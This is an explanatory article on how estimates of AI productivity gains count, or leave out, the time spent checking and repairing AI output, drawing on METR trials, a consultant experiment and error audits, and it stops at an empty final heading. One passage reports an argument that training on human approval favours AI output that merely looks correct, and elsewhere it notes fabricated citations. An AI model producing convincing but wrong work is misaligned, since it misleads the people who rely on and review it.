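# Counting the cost of checking in estimates of AI productivity gains

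## What it costs to check AI output, and who pays

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code or analysis from a written request within seconds or minutes. Employers, economists and the companies that make the tools have tried to estimate how much working time this saves, mostly by comparing how long a job takes with and without the tool. The comparison is difficult because some of the output contains errors that are not obvious, such as a figure from the wrong year, a citation to a court case that does not exist, or code that looks fine but fails in use. Somebody has to find and correct these errors or bear the consequences. The size of the estimated gain depends on whether the estimate includes that work and whose time it counts.

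Checking, or verification, is the work of finding out whether an output is correct and fit to use. The verification burden is the total time, attention and money that checking takes, whoever bears it. Generation cost covers specifying the task, waiting for the AI's draft, and paying for the computing. Repair cost is the time spent correcting or redoing a draft after someone finds an error in it. An escaped error is one still present when the work goes out for use. Checking is easily confused with repair, but it takes a worker's time even when the draft turns out to be flawless and needs no repair.

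### The sum for assisted time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, writes the length of an AI-assisted job as a sum:

assisted time = specifying + waiting + checking + repairing

A draft is repaired only when it contains an error and the check finds it, so the average job takes P + L + V + q × s × R minutes. P is the time spent specifying the job, L the time spent waiting, V the time spent checking and R the time a repair takes. The chance that the draft contains an error is q, and the chance that the check catches it is s. Computing costs go in a separate column, in money.

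Net time saved is the unaided time minus this total. The unaided time has to come from the same kind of worker doing the same work without the tool. The baseline also needs an error rate, because people make mistakes by hand too.

A perfect draft still takes P + L + V, since the worker who receives it does not know that it is perfect. When s falls, the worker misses more errors, makes fewer repairs and finishes sooner, so the total gets smaller, because the sum does not count the errors that escape.

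In a thought experiment by Lijo, two analysts use the same AI model for the same task, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. The brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the AI draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6.

The analyst who checked the draft saved 56 minutes, and the analyst who accepted it unchecked saved 84. The checked brief is right, but the other contains two wrong figures, and the 28-minute difference is the time it took to find and fix them. Lijo describes the 28 minutes as borrowed, at an interest rate that depends on who finds the errors. If a colleague notices them the same afternoon and corrects them in ten minutes, accepting the draft still saved time overall. If a client makes an investment based on them, the harm outweighs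 the time saved. The analyst's recorded time leaves out these consequences because they arise after the analyst has finished.

### Why it is harder than checking a colleague

Offices have always checked work before it goes out, but AI output gives the checker fewer signs of error. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, acknowledges that the verification burden belongs to a long line of problems with automation, and compares using an AI tool to supervising an extremely fast and polished intern. A human intern's clumsy passage, worried question or record of past slips can alert the supervisor to mistakes, whereas an AI tool presents good and bad work in the same confident prose. Feigh adds that readers tend to find fluent material more credible, so the polish makes checking harder.

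Better models have not removed this difficulty and may make it worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a shift from obvious fabrications to plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, whose errors are harder to catch. Some evidence suggests that users also check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's own model, from one week. When Claude produced a document, code or another finished object, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have checked the output outside the chat, for instance by running the code, so these figures are only suggestive.

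The amount of checking also depends on whether the tool indicates how confident it is in each part of its output. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI models from four families on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and worked out how much of the output a person would still have to review. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, a person had to review all of it, because nothing distinguished the parts that needed attention. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors affected no more than 1% of items in 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries of real fund filings, however, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct output from incorrect output.

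It is also usually harder to know when to stop checking a brief than when to stop writing one. Feigh points out that a checker cannot be sure there is any error to find, and doesn't know what an error would look like or where it would be. An hour of checking that finds nothing may mean that the brief is sound or that the checker missed something, and it feels like wasted effort either way. Feigh compares this to airport screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones because they come to expect that nothing is there. Each error found also adds work, because someone has to correct it and check again.

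This arrangement is older than chatbots. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods considered an imaginary computer consultant of the kind that designers were then building. The user enters data, and the machine returns a solution that the user can accept or reject. The user remains responsible for the outcome but has little practical say in how the machine reaches its solution. Woods called this a double bind and saw two bad responses to it. Users either reject everything, or give up their own judgement because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine are too serious. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind, because the specialist takes on both the authority and the responsibility. With an AI tool, the responsibility stays with the user. Feigh sees the verification burden as basically the effort of regaining authority over work that the user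 has partly handed over but must still answer for.

Woods also considered an obvious remedy, in which the user solves the problem independently and compares the two answers. The analyst with the brief would spend the full 90 minutes and then read the AI draft. This kind of checking may improve the work, but it cannot save time.

### Who pays

In the simplest case, users spend their own time checking. Feigh mentions an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI and, after catching enough mistakes, now sets aside time to check them thoroughly. That time is part of the assistant's job, so anyone timing the job will count it.

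Displaced checking is checking or repair that falls on someone other than the AI user, so timing the user will miss it. Colleagues are the most obvious people it could fall on. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of AI coding agents, found that 55% of the 299 people who answered the question reported handling colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and reported spending a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. The survey asked separately how much time each respondent's own tool saved, and that figure doesn't include the 1.6 hours. Displaced checking also happens outside software, for example when office workers receive poor AI-generated documents.

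An organisation can sometimes choose who does the checking. A university that issues AI-written study materials can have a tutor check them or leave that to the students, who are in effect the clients. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of such materials in a university course, favours the tutor, particularly in large classes, where one check serves many students. It also recommends counting the hours in the tutor's workload. If tutors on insecure contracts did the checking in unrecorded hours, it warns, this would "convert an efficiency gain into unpaid work".

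Publishing work multiplies the time spent checking it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that the author of a scientific paper works out the structure of its argument once, but every reviewer, reader and later user who wants to know whether the argument holds has to reconstruct it. Suppose an AI draft saves its author an hour, but ten readers each need ten extra minutes to check that it is right. The readers spend 100 extra minutes, so the eleven people together lose 40 minutes.

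The public also bears some of the burden of checking, when false material circulates and someone has to refute it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the costs of generating and checking deliberately misleading articles. With the cheapest models, generating an article cost about 0.1 cents, and having an AI agent fact-check it cost over 20 cents. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the average cost of checking. Honest office work is different, but the gap shows that a draft can be cheap to generate and expensive to check. *AI Debt*, a preprint on costs that AI users pass to others, concludes that measurement has to cover the whole workflow, not just the user's time.

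### The claim, premise by premise

The argument against published estimates of AI productivity gains has four premises: AI output may be wrong, someone must therefore check it, checking takes time or money, and the estimates leave this out. Each premise holds in some settings but not others, and much of the public disagreement comes from people applying conclusions from one setting to another.

Error rates vary widely by task. In Ahuja's tests, every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, though the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The models correctly reconciled a closing balance against a log of transactions only 80% of the time on average, with one model scoring 32% and the best two above 97%. Success rates are also lower for longer tasks. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's own data, gives a success rate of about 60% for tasks under an hour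 that reached Claude through its programming interface, and about 45% for tasks over five hours. Lijo had a small recent Claude model draft the brief with three companies' figures 140 times, and every draft was correct. Lijo invented the two wrong figures in the thought experiment, and a current tool may well not produce them.

Whether someone needs to check AI output depends on the consequences of an error. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Some of those who did not check used AI only for entertainment or trivial tasks, which is a good reason not to check. Others said that they trusted the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it, which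 are worse reasons if the work matters. Some respondents (11%) said they checked when a result looked suspicious, but Kelley and colleagues note that this fails when the only errors present are hard to spot.

Checking takes a lot of effort when it resembles doing the work again. Ahuja's rule of thumb is that a tool is worth using even if a person reviews everything, provided that checking an item takes much less effort than producing it, as with a field copied from a document. The tool is not worth using where checking takes nearly as much thought as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement. The absolute cost matters too. If an AI fact-check is good enough for the purpose, the 20 cents in *VEX-Bench* is trivial compared with the cost of an hour of an analyst's time, even though it is far more than the cost of generation.

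Some estimates of AI productivity gains leave out checking. In a research note, Anthropic estimated from Claude conversations that the tool speeds up individual tasks by about 80%, but said its method could not account for time people spend validating the work outside the chat. According to The Decoder, the company later halved its productivity estimate after taking Claude's failures into account. The best-known randomised trials time people until they finish the task, so their results include whatever checking the participants chose to do. Ahuja objects that these trials never measure the cost of checking, and it is true that they don't measure it separately. They also miss the checking that participants skipped and the work that fell to others afterwards.

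Even if all four premises held, they would show only that the gains are smaller than advertised. Some headlines go much further. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, a Futurism article about Feigh's essay, Wilkins (2026) wrote that errors were "erasing any productivity gains" and concluded that AI is more trouble than it is worth. But Feigh had written that economists found real improvements in office work, and that the studies "do not establish that there is a universal verification 'tax'".

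The available figures mostly support Feigh's version. In a survey by the software vendor Workday, reported by Benefits and Pensions Monitor, 85% of employees said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, and they estimated that they lost 40% of that time to correcting, rewriting and fact-checking. By their own account, they kept more than half of the time saved. In four of the nine published results that Lijo compares, people using AI worked faster with no loss of quality. The result that sceptics cite most often, and that Feigh cites too, is a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, using the tools of early 2025. In METR's follow-up late that year, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though there were only nine of them and METR warned that selection may have skewed the sample.

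## Timing the whole job, with and without AI

In both of its trials with software developers, METR timed each piece of work until it was finished. Many published estimates rely on other evidence, such as a model's prediction of how long a task would have taken by hand or a worker's impression of the past month. Two estimates can differ simply because they cover different things, so the first things to check are what was timed, if anything, and when the timing stopped.

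### Four kinds of estimate

Timed experiments come closest to measuring net time saved. Researchers decide at random whether a person may use the AI tool for a piece of work, then record how long that person takes to hand it over. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with 96 Google engineers on a complex programming task. They estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

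The result includes the time participants spent on their own checking and repair, but it is too favourable to the tool if they passed errors on to others. The choice of task can also favour the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the experiment behind one of the largest reported gains, 56%, asked developers to write a very basic web server and showed them the automatic tests it had to pass. With those tests, checking took almost no effort, which is rarely true of ordinary work.

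To estimate time savings from logs of AI use, analysts have a model estimate how long the logged work would have taken by hand, then divide that by the time in the log. Anthropic used this method on chat logs to get its figure of 80%. METR tried it on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR counted a person as working during every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. It estimated that the tasks were between 1.5 and 13 times faster with AI.

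A window that someone spent reading the agent's code or trying out the program counts as zero time if they typed nothing to the agent. METR also gives other reasons for calling the results a soft upper bound. Staff used the agent for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, the logs cover only work for which people expected AI to help, and the model tended to estimate longer unaided times than the staff did. A researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings is 2.5 times faster over the day, and that figure doesn't account for whether the extra code was worth having. Some estimates leave out human time altogether, such as the "100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement of its GDPval benchmark, which Lijo identifies as the model's own running time.

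Self-reports are easy to collect but probably overstate the gains too. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some unimportant tasks much faster. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, though the project hardly needed one.

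METR doubted even the lower figures. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR tentatively suggests this was because they knew how badly people had misjudged such things before. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

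Some studies measure output instead of time, counting lines of code, documents or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Becker and colleagues cite field studies that found increases of 14% to 51% on such measures. AI can raise these counts without anyone getting more done, because the code is wordier or people split the same work into smaller pieces. The counts also leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing the output. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast size of the task, when they could use AI. That difference could easily be chance, but anyone who had only the line counts would have reported a gain, even though the same developers took longer with AI.

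### The ceiling on speedup

However good the model is, even a perfect draft takes P + L + V minutes to specify, wait for and check. Lijo turns this into an upper limit:

speedup ≤ H / (P + L + V)

Here H is the unaided time, and repair is missing because a perfect draft needs none.

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one processor and spends 20 of them on steps that have to happen one after another. Adding processors can shrink the other 80 seconds almost to nothing, but the program will still take at least 20 seconds, so it can't run more than five times faster. In AI-assisted work, the time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the speedup in the same way.

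The one-page brief took 90 minutes by hand and 34 with AI and a proper check, a speedup of about 2.6. Lijo does not divide up the 34 minutes, but suppose that the analyst spent 3 minutes specifying the task, 1 waiting, 26 checking and 4 fixing the two wrong figures. A model that never made a mistake would save the 4 minutes of fixing and raise the speedup to 3. If it also answered instantly, the speedup would be 3.1. Halving the checking time instead would cut the job to 21 minutes and raise the speedup to 4.3, even with the two errors still to fix. The analyst who accepted the draft after 6 minutes, with almost no checking, got a speedup of 15.

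Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that the limit applies to longer jobs too. Liang models a task as a series of decisions, in which the human has to specify what the AI cannot infer, inspect some share of the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. This work grows in proportion to the task, so twice the job takes about twice the human effort, and a better AI model only lowers the effort per decision. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is built into the assumptions. Where a machine can do the checking, for example by running tests on code, the effort per decision falls, but the total effort on novel work still grows with the task, because somebody has to specify what the AI cannot infer. The only exception is routine work that a machine can also check. The ceiling is worked out for a given checking time, although a worker with good reason to trust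 the tool may sensibly check less.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

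The timing covered the work up to submission and any changes a reviewer then asked for, but not the reviewer's own time. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

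The developers accurately reported how long a task had taken. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, their reported times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. Their mistake was in comparing the job with a version of it that they had never done, and people answering a survey about time saved have to make the same comparison.

The recordings also provide a rare measurement of time spent checking. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of work with AI available, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. In Cursor, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

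If a job takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, 9% of the time with AI is about 11 minutes. That probably understates the checking, because the labels put testing and debugging in a separate category, though it also includes some repair. Eleven minutes would be easy to make up if most drafts were usable, but developers usually threw the result away after prompting, waiting and reading. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then discarded all of its work and wrote the change by hand.

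The setting was hard for AI. The developers knew their projects very well, including many things nobody had written down, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. On tasks where they had forecast time savings of a third or more, AI did not slow them down. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers or later tools. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly useful as evidence about how people misjudge their own speed.

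### The follow-up, and why it probably understates the gain

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten of them came from the earlier trial, although Lijo found only nine of these in the published data. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were very weak evidence. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

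The larger problem was which tasks got into the trial. By then many developers used coding agents, which can work through a task largely on their own, and some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

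A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or about 28% overall. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, it will find a saving of 5%, however carefully the researchers time the rest. This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup.

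METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

The earlier trial partly shared this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant recalls not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment on tasks that felt important or daunting. The 19% figure may therefore somewhat overstate the slowdown.

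A lower bound on time saved is not a lower bound on value. Some developers in the follow-up told METR that they now chose tasks that suited AI. Hours saved on a task chosen because AI could do it quickly may be worth less than hours saved on work the developers would have done anyway.

### Several agents at once

Timing a single task assumes that a person does one thing at a time. Developers with agents often start one task and turn to another while the agent works. Several told METR that this made it hard to report how long each task had taken.

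Suppose that two tasks would each take 80 minutes by hand. With an AI agent, each needs 10 minutes of specifying, 40 minutes of the agent working and 20 minutes of checking. A developer specifies both, waits, and checks them one after the other, finishing 90 minutes after the start. Measured from start to handover, the first task took 70 minutes and the second 80. The total of 150 minutes suggests almost no gain over the 160 minutes by hand. The developer's active time was 60 minutes, which gives a speedup of 2.7, while the 90 minutes of elapsed time give a speedup of 1.8. Which figure is right depends on whether the developer did anything useful in the 30 minutes between specifying and checking.

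METR analysed transcripts from seven of its staff. The person with the highest time saving ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, and the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR concluded that its trials, in which people worked on one task at a time, may have understated what AI can do. It wants future trials to let people work on several tasks at once or to give them larger tasks. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, and somebody has to check them all.

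### What METR has measured since

One alternative METR listed in February was to give everybody the same task, so that nobody could hold back the best tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note from 30 November, describes a pilot of this. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

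The design avoids two of the follow-up's problems because nobody has to work without AI and the script's running time shows whether two results are equally good. But without an unaided baseline, it can only measure how much better one model is than another, not the net time either saves. Few tasks have results this easy to score, and the newer model's advantage might be smaller where checking is slow.

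METR has also assessed a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff had extensive access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Such an assessment is far harder for outsiders to check than a set of task times.

### One data set, several answers

METR published the task times from its early-2025 trial, and Lijo re-analysed them. The 246 tasks support at least four different headline results, depending on how the analyst averages the times and whether they correct for a chance imbalance in the random assignment.

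| Extra time with AI | Corrected for forecast task length | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task (geometric mean) | 19% | 23% |
| Total hours (ratio of means) | 24% | 34% |

The two averages measure different things, so they can give different results without any arithmetical mistake. Suppose somebody could time each of two tasks both with and without AI. AI doubles the length of the short task, from 10 minutes to 20, and halves the long one, from 100 to 50. The geometric mean shows no change, because it treats a doubling and a halving as cancelling out. Total time falls from 110 minutes to 70, a saving of 36%. A third method, which averages the two tasks' ratios of time with AI to time without it, shows a 25% increase.

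Lijo attributes the gap between 19% and 24% in METR's data to greater variation in task times with AI. A few long overruns add a lot of hours without changing the typical task much. Whether tasks are long or short has little to do with the gap. METR's 19% is the figure for the typical task. Lijo recommends the 24% average because it is more useful to a manager estimating how many hours a team will need.

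The 34% is less useful because, by chance, the tasks on which developers could use AI were slightly longer to begin with. The developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. The corrected column adjusts for this difference. Becker and colleagues also reported the 34% and explained why they did not use it as their headline figure.

With only sixteen developers, the choice of statistical method also matters. Lijo used a method designed for small groups and found that the interval around the 19% just included zero. In the follow-up, the returning developers' saving was 18% on the typical task and 25% in total hours.

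None of these averages shows how often AI helped. Each developer did each task once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. For example, suppose three tasks done by hand took 60, 90 and 120 minutes, and three similar ones done with AI took 70, 100 and 130. Those times would result if AI added ten minutes to every task. They would also result if AI slowed one task from 60 minutes to 130 but helped on the other two, cutting them from 90 to 70 and from 120 to 100. For METR's trial, Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. Running more tasks would hardly narrow that range, and having developers do each task twice would not solve the problem either, because they would already know the solution the second time.

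### Running a trial of your own

An organisation can time its own work along the following lines.

1. Fix the start and stop points. Start the clock when the worker receives the task, so that writing the request to the AI counts. Stop it when the work is ready for use, including any corrections after a reviewer sends it back, and record the reviewer's time as well.
2. Randomise. Have workers list their tasks first and commit to finishing them all, then flip a coin for each. Where people run several agents at once, flip the coin for whole days or batches of tasks. If nobody will work without AI, compare two tools and make no claim about unaided work.
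3. Observe the times as the work happens, in both groups, and log checking and repair separately. Do not ask people afterwards how much time they saved.
4. Name the average, and give its margin of error. Lijo calculates that a trial the size of METR's first one can reliably detect only a difference of about 25%, and that detecting 10% would take about 1,350 tasks.

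## Counting the errors that get through, and pricing them

A trial that records only times favours whoever checks least, like the analyst who sent out the one-page brief almost unchecked. Lijo compares this to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who for a while shaved with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he cut his throat and spent two minutes bandaging it. To find out whether an AI tool is worth using, an organisation has to count the errors left in the finished work as well as the minutes spent.

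### Auditing the finished work

Lijo proposes a blind audit. A coin flip decides which tasks workers do with AI. After they hand the work over, an independent auditor examines all of it without knowing which pieces involved AI. The auditor looks for anything that the person who asked for the work would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation. The result is a single number:

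extra escaped errors = share of AI-assisted work with an error − share of unaided work with an error

If 8% of briefs written with AI contain an error, against 5% of briefs written by hand, using the tool results in three more briefs with errors per 100. The number is negative if the tool catches mistakes workers would otherwise have made. The auditor has to see the work after the worker has checked it, because an audit of raw AI drafts would measure how often the model makes errors, not how often those errors reach a client.

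The group working without AI provides the baseline error rate. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses published corrections to catalogue factual errors in text that people had written and proofread. Without a comparison group, researchers would blame the AI tool for errors like these that would have happened anyway.

The comparison also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. Some earlier studies found AI summaries more factually consistent than human ones, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries scored higher. The earlier studies typically counted anything in a summary that was not in the source document as an error. That rule penalises human writers for accurate additions, because they often add outside facts on purpose to give context, whereas AI models more often make up what they add.

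An organisation learns very little from a small audit when errors are rare. If the auditor in the example above checked 50 briefs from each group, they would find perhaps four errors in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 8%, the organisation would have to audit about 1,050 briefs from each group.

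### What audits miss

Auditors miss errors as well. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so an audit can catch many more errors by using several different reviewers. Litvak did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

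The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI models that review clinical notes. It compared pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a fact from the consultation. When a model gave each note a single score, it ranked the incomplete note lower only about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The figure rose to about 79% when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A human auditor can work the same way, by listing what a piece of work ought to contain before reading it.

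If auditors miss the same share of errors in AI-assisted and unaided work, the audit will understate the difference in error rates but still show correctly which is higher. If errors in AI-assisted work are harder to spot, the audit can get the order wrong. Suppose that 10% of AI-assisted work and 7% of unaided work contain an error, and that auditors catch 60% of the errors in the first group and 90% in the second. The measured error rates will be 6% and 6.3%, so the tool will appear to have made the work slightly more accurate.

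*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-written research, offers two arguments, but no measurements, for expecting such a gap. AI errors do not resemble the human errors reviewers are used to, and training on human approval favours output that looks correct. The safest audits compare the work with a known answer, as Lijo did by having a program check each figure in the AI-written briefs against the company's filing.

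### Four possible results

Once an organisation knows both how much time it saved and how many extra errors got through, its result falls into one of four cases. Lijo sorts published studies into these cases, using whatever measure of quality each study reported.

| Result with AI | Does the tool pay? | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and better | Yes, whatever an error costs | Writing tasks: 40% less time, grades 18% higher |
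| Faster and worse | Only if errors are cheap enough | Consultants on a task beyond the model's reach |
| Slower and better | Only if errors are expensive enough | Physicians reasoning through patient cases |
| Slower and worse | No, whatever an error costs | METR's early-2025 trial of software developers |

Only the two middle cases need a price on errors. A tool that is faster than unaided work and equally accurate belongs with the first case, and one that takes just as long but makes more errors belongs with the last.

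The same tool can fall into different cases for different people. In a study of customer-support agents that Lijo includes, less-skilled agents became faster and better with AI, while the most skilled gained little or no speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Some of these placements are uncertain. METR's trial counts as "worse" because developers spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing their work after review when they could use AI, compared with 9.7 minutes when they could not. That difference could be due to chance, and repairs after review are only a rough measure of the errors that get through.

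### The break-even error cost

For a tool that is faster but less accurate, the net saving on an average task is:

net saving = minutes saved − (extra escaped errors per task × cost of one error)

The cost of an error here is the time that anybody, including clients and colleagues, spends dealing with it after handover. Setting the net saving to zero gives the cost at which the tool stops paying:

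break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so the break-even point is 600 minutes per extra error. The tool saves time overall if those errors take less than ten hours each, on average, to deal with.

The test is reversed for a tool that is slower but more accurate. If it adds 6 minutes per task and prevents two errors per 100 tasks, it adds 300 minutes of work for each error prevented, so it is worth using only if avoiding an error is worth more than that.

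Lijo prefers the break-even to a single score that combines speed and quality, because someone has to set the price of an error in advance to calculate a combined score. A wrong figure in a board memo costs far more than a wrong colour on a slide. Readers can compare the break-even with their own costs. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its extra cost.

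The figure to compare with the break-even is the average loss per error, which a few disasters can dominate. Suppose that 99 out of 100 errors that get through take 30 minutes to fix, and the hundredth loses a client, a loss equivalent to about 100,000 minutes, or roughly a year of one person's work. The average loss is then about 1,030 minutes, so the tool in the example produces a net loss, though a manager who judged by the typical error would decide to use it.

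The break-even can also be very imprecise, because calculating it means dividing by a small number that is hard to measure. If the audit shows only that there are between one and five extra errors per 100 tasks, the break-even for the same 18 minutes is between 360 and 1,800 minutes.

### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment in which AI made some work faster but worse. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group each did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

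About half of the consultants had to advise a fictional company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong when given the materials and instructions, while a careful consultant would get it right.

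| Group | Correct | Average time | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | about 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | about 47 minutes |

The consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes each, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives Lijo's figure of about 47 minutes saved per additional wrong answer. Redoing the task by hand takes 37.7 minutes, so the tool would still save a little time if a manager spotted each wrong answer within a few minutes and sent it back. If the client invested in the wrong brand, the loss would outweigh the time saved.

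Consultants who received the overview finished sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone but were less often right, although the difference in accuracy could be chance. Lijo suggests that the consultants may have trusted the tool too much. They might instead have judged the tool correctly but checked little because they thought a mistake in an experiment didn't matter. The published data cannot separate the two explanations. The consultants did have a reason to avoid mistakes, though, since the bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that affected their bonuses.

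The experiment also shows why an audit needs a known correct answer. Graders who did not know the correct recommendation scored each response for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and they gave higher scores to the consultants who used AI, even among the responses that were wrong. An audit based on how convincing the work was would have ranked the AI groups first.

The other half of the consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch, in 18 steps that included market analysis and a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 reached the last step about 25% sooner and completed 12% more of the steps, and graders scored their work more than 30% higher. Because the work was both faster and better, there is no need to put a price on errors. The quality scores depend on graders' opinions, which the brand task showed can favour AI-assisted work. But when Dell'Acqua and colleagues had specialists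 in shoe design grade the answers again, the specialists found an even larger improvement.

The consultants used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, so the 47 minutes can't be assumed to apply to a 2026 model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model can bring any given task within AI's capabilities. The 24.5-point drop also doesn't show how often AI misled consultants, even in 2023, because it comes from a single task designed so that the model would fail.

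The experiment is still good evidence that skilled people can fail to notice when a task is beyond a tool's abilities. These consultants were doing familiar work and could have ignored the AI. The control group's error rate, 15.5%, does not depend on the model. Newer models are more capable, so they would probably also produce gains on the shoe task, but the size of those gains may have changed.

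Gans (2026) concludes in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI providers should report performance for each category of task, because a single benchmark score can hide the tasks on which a model fails. An organisation could then weight the results by its own mix of work, or audit that mix before committing to a tool.

### Why people miss errors

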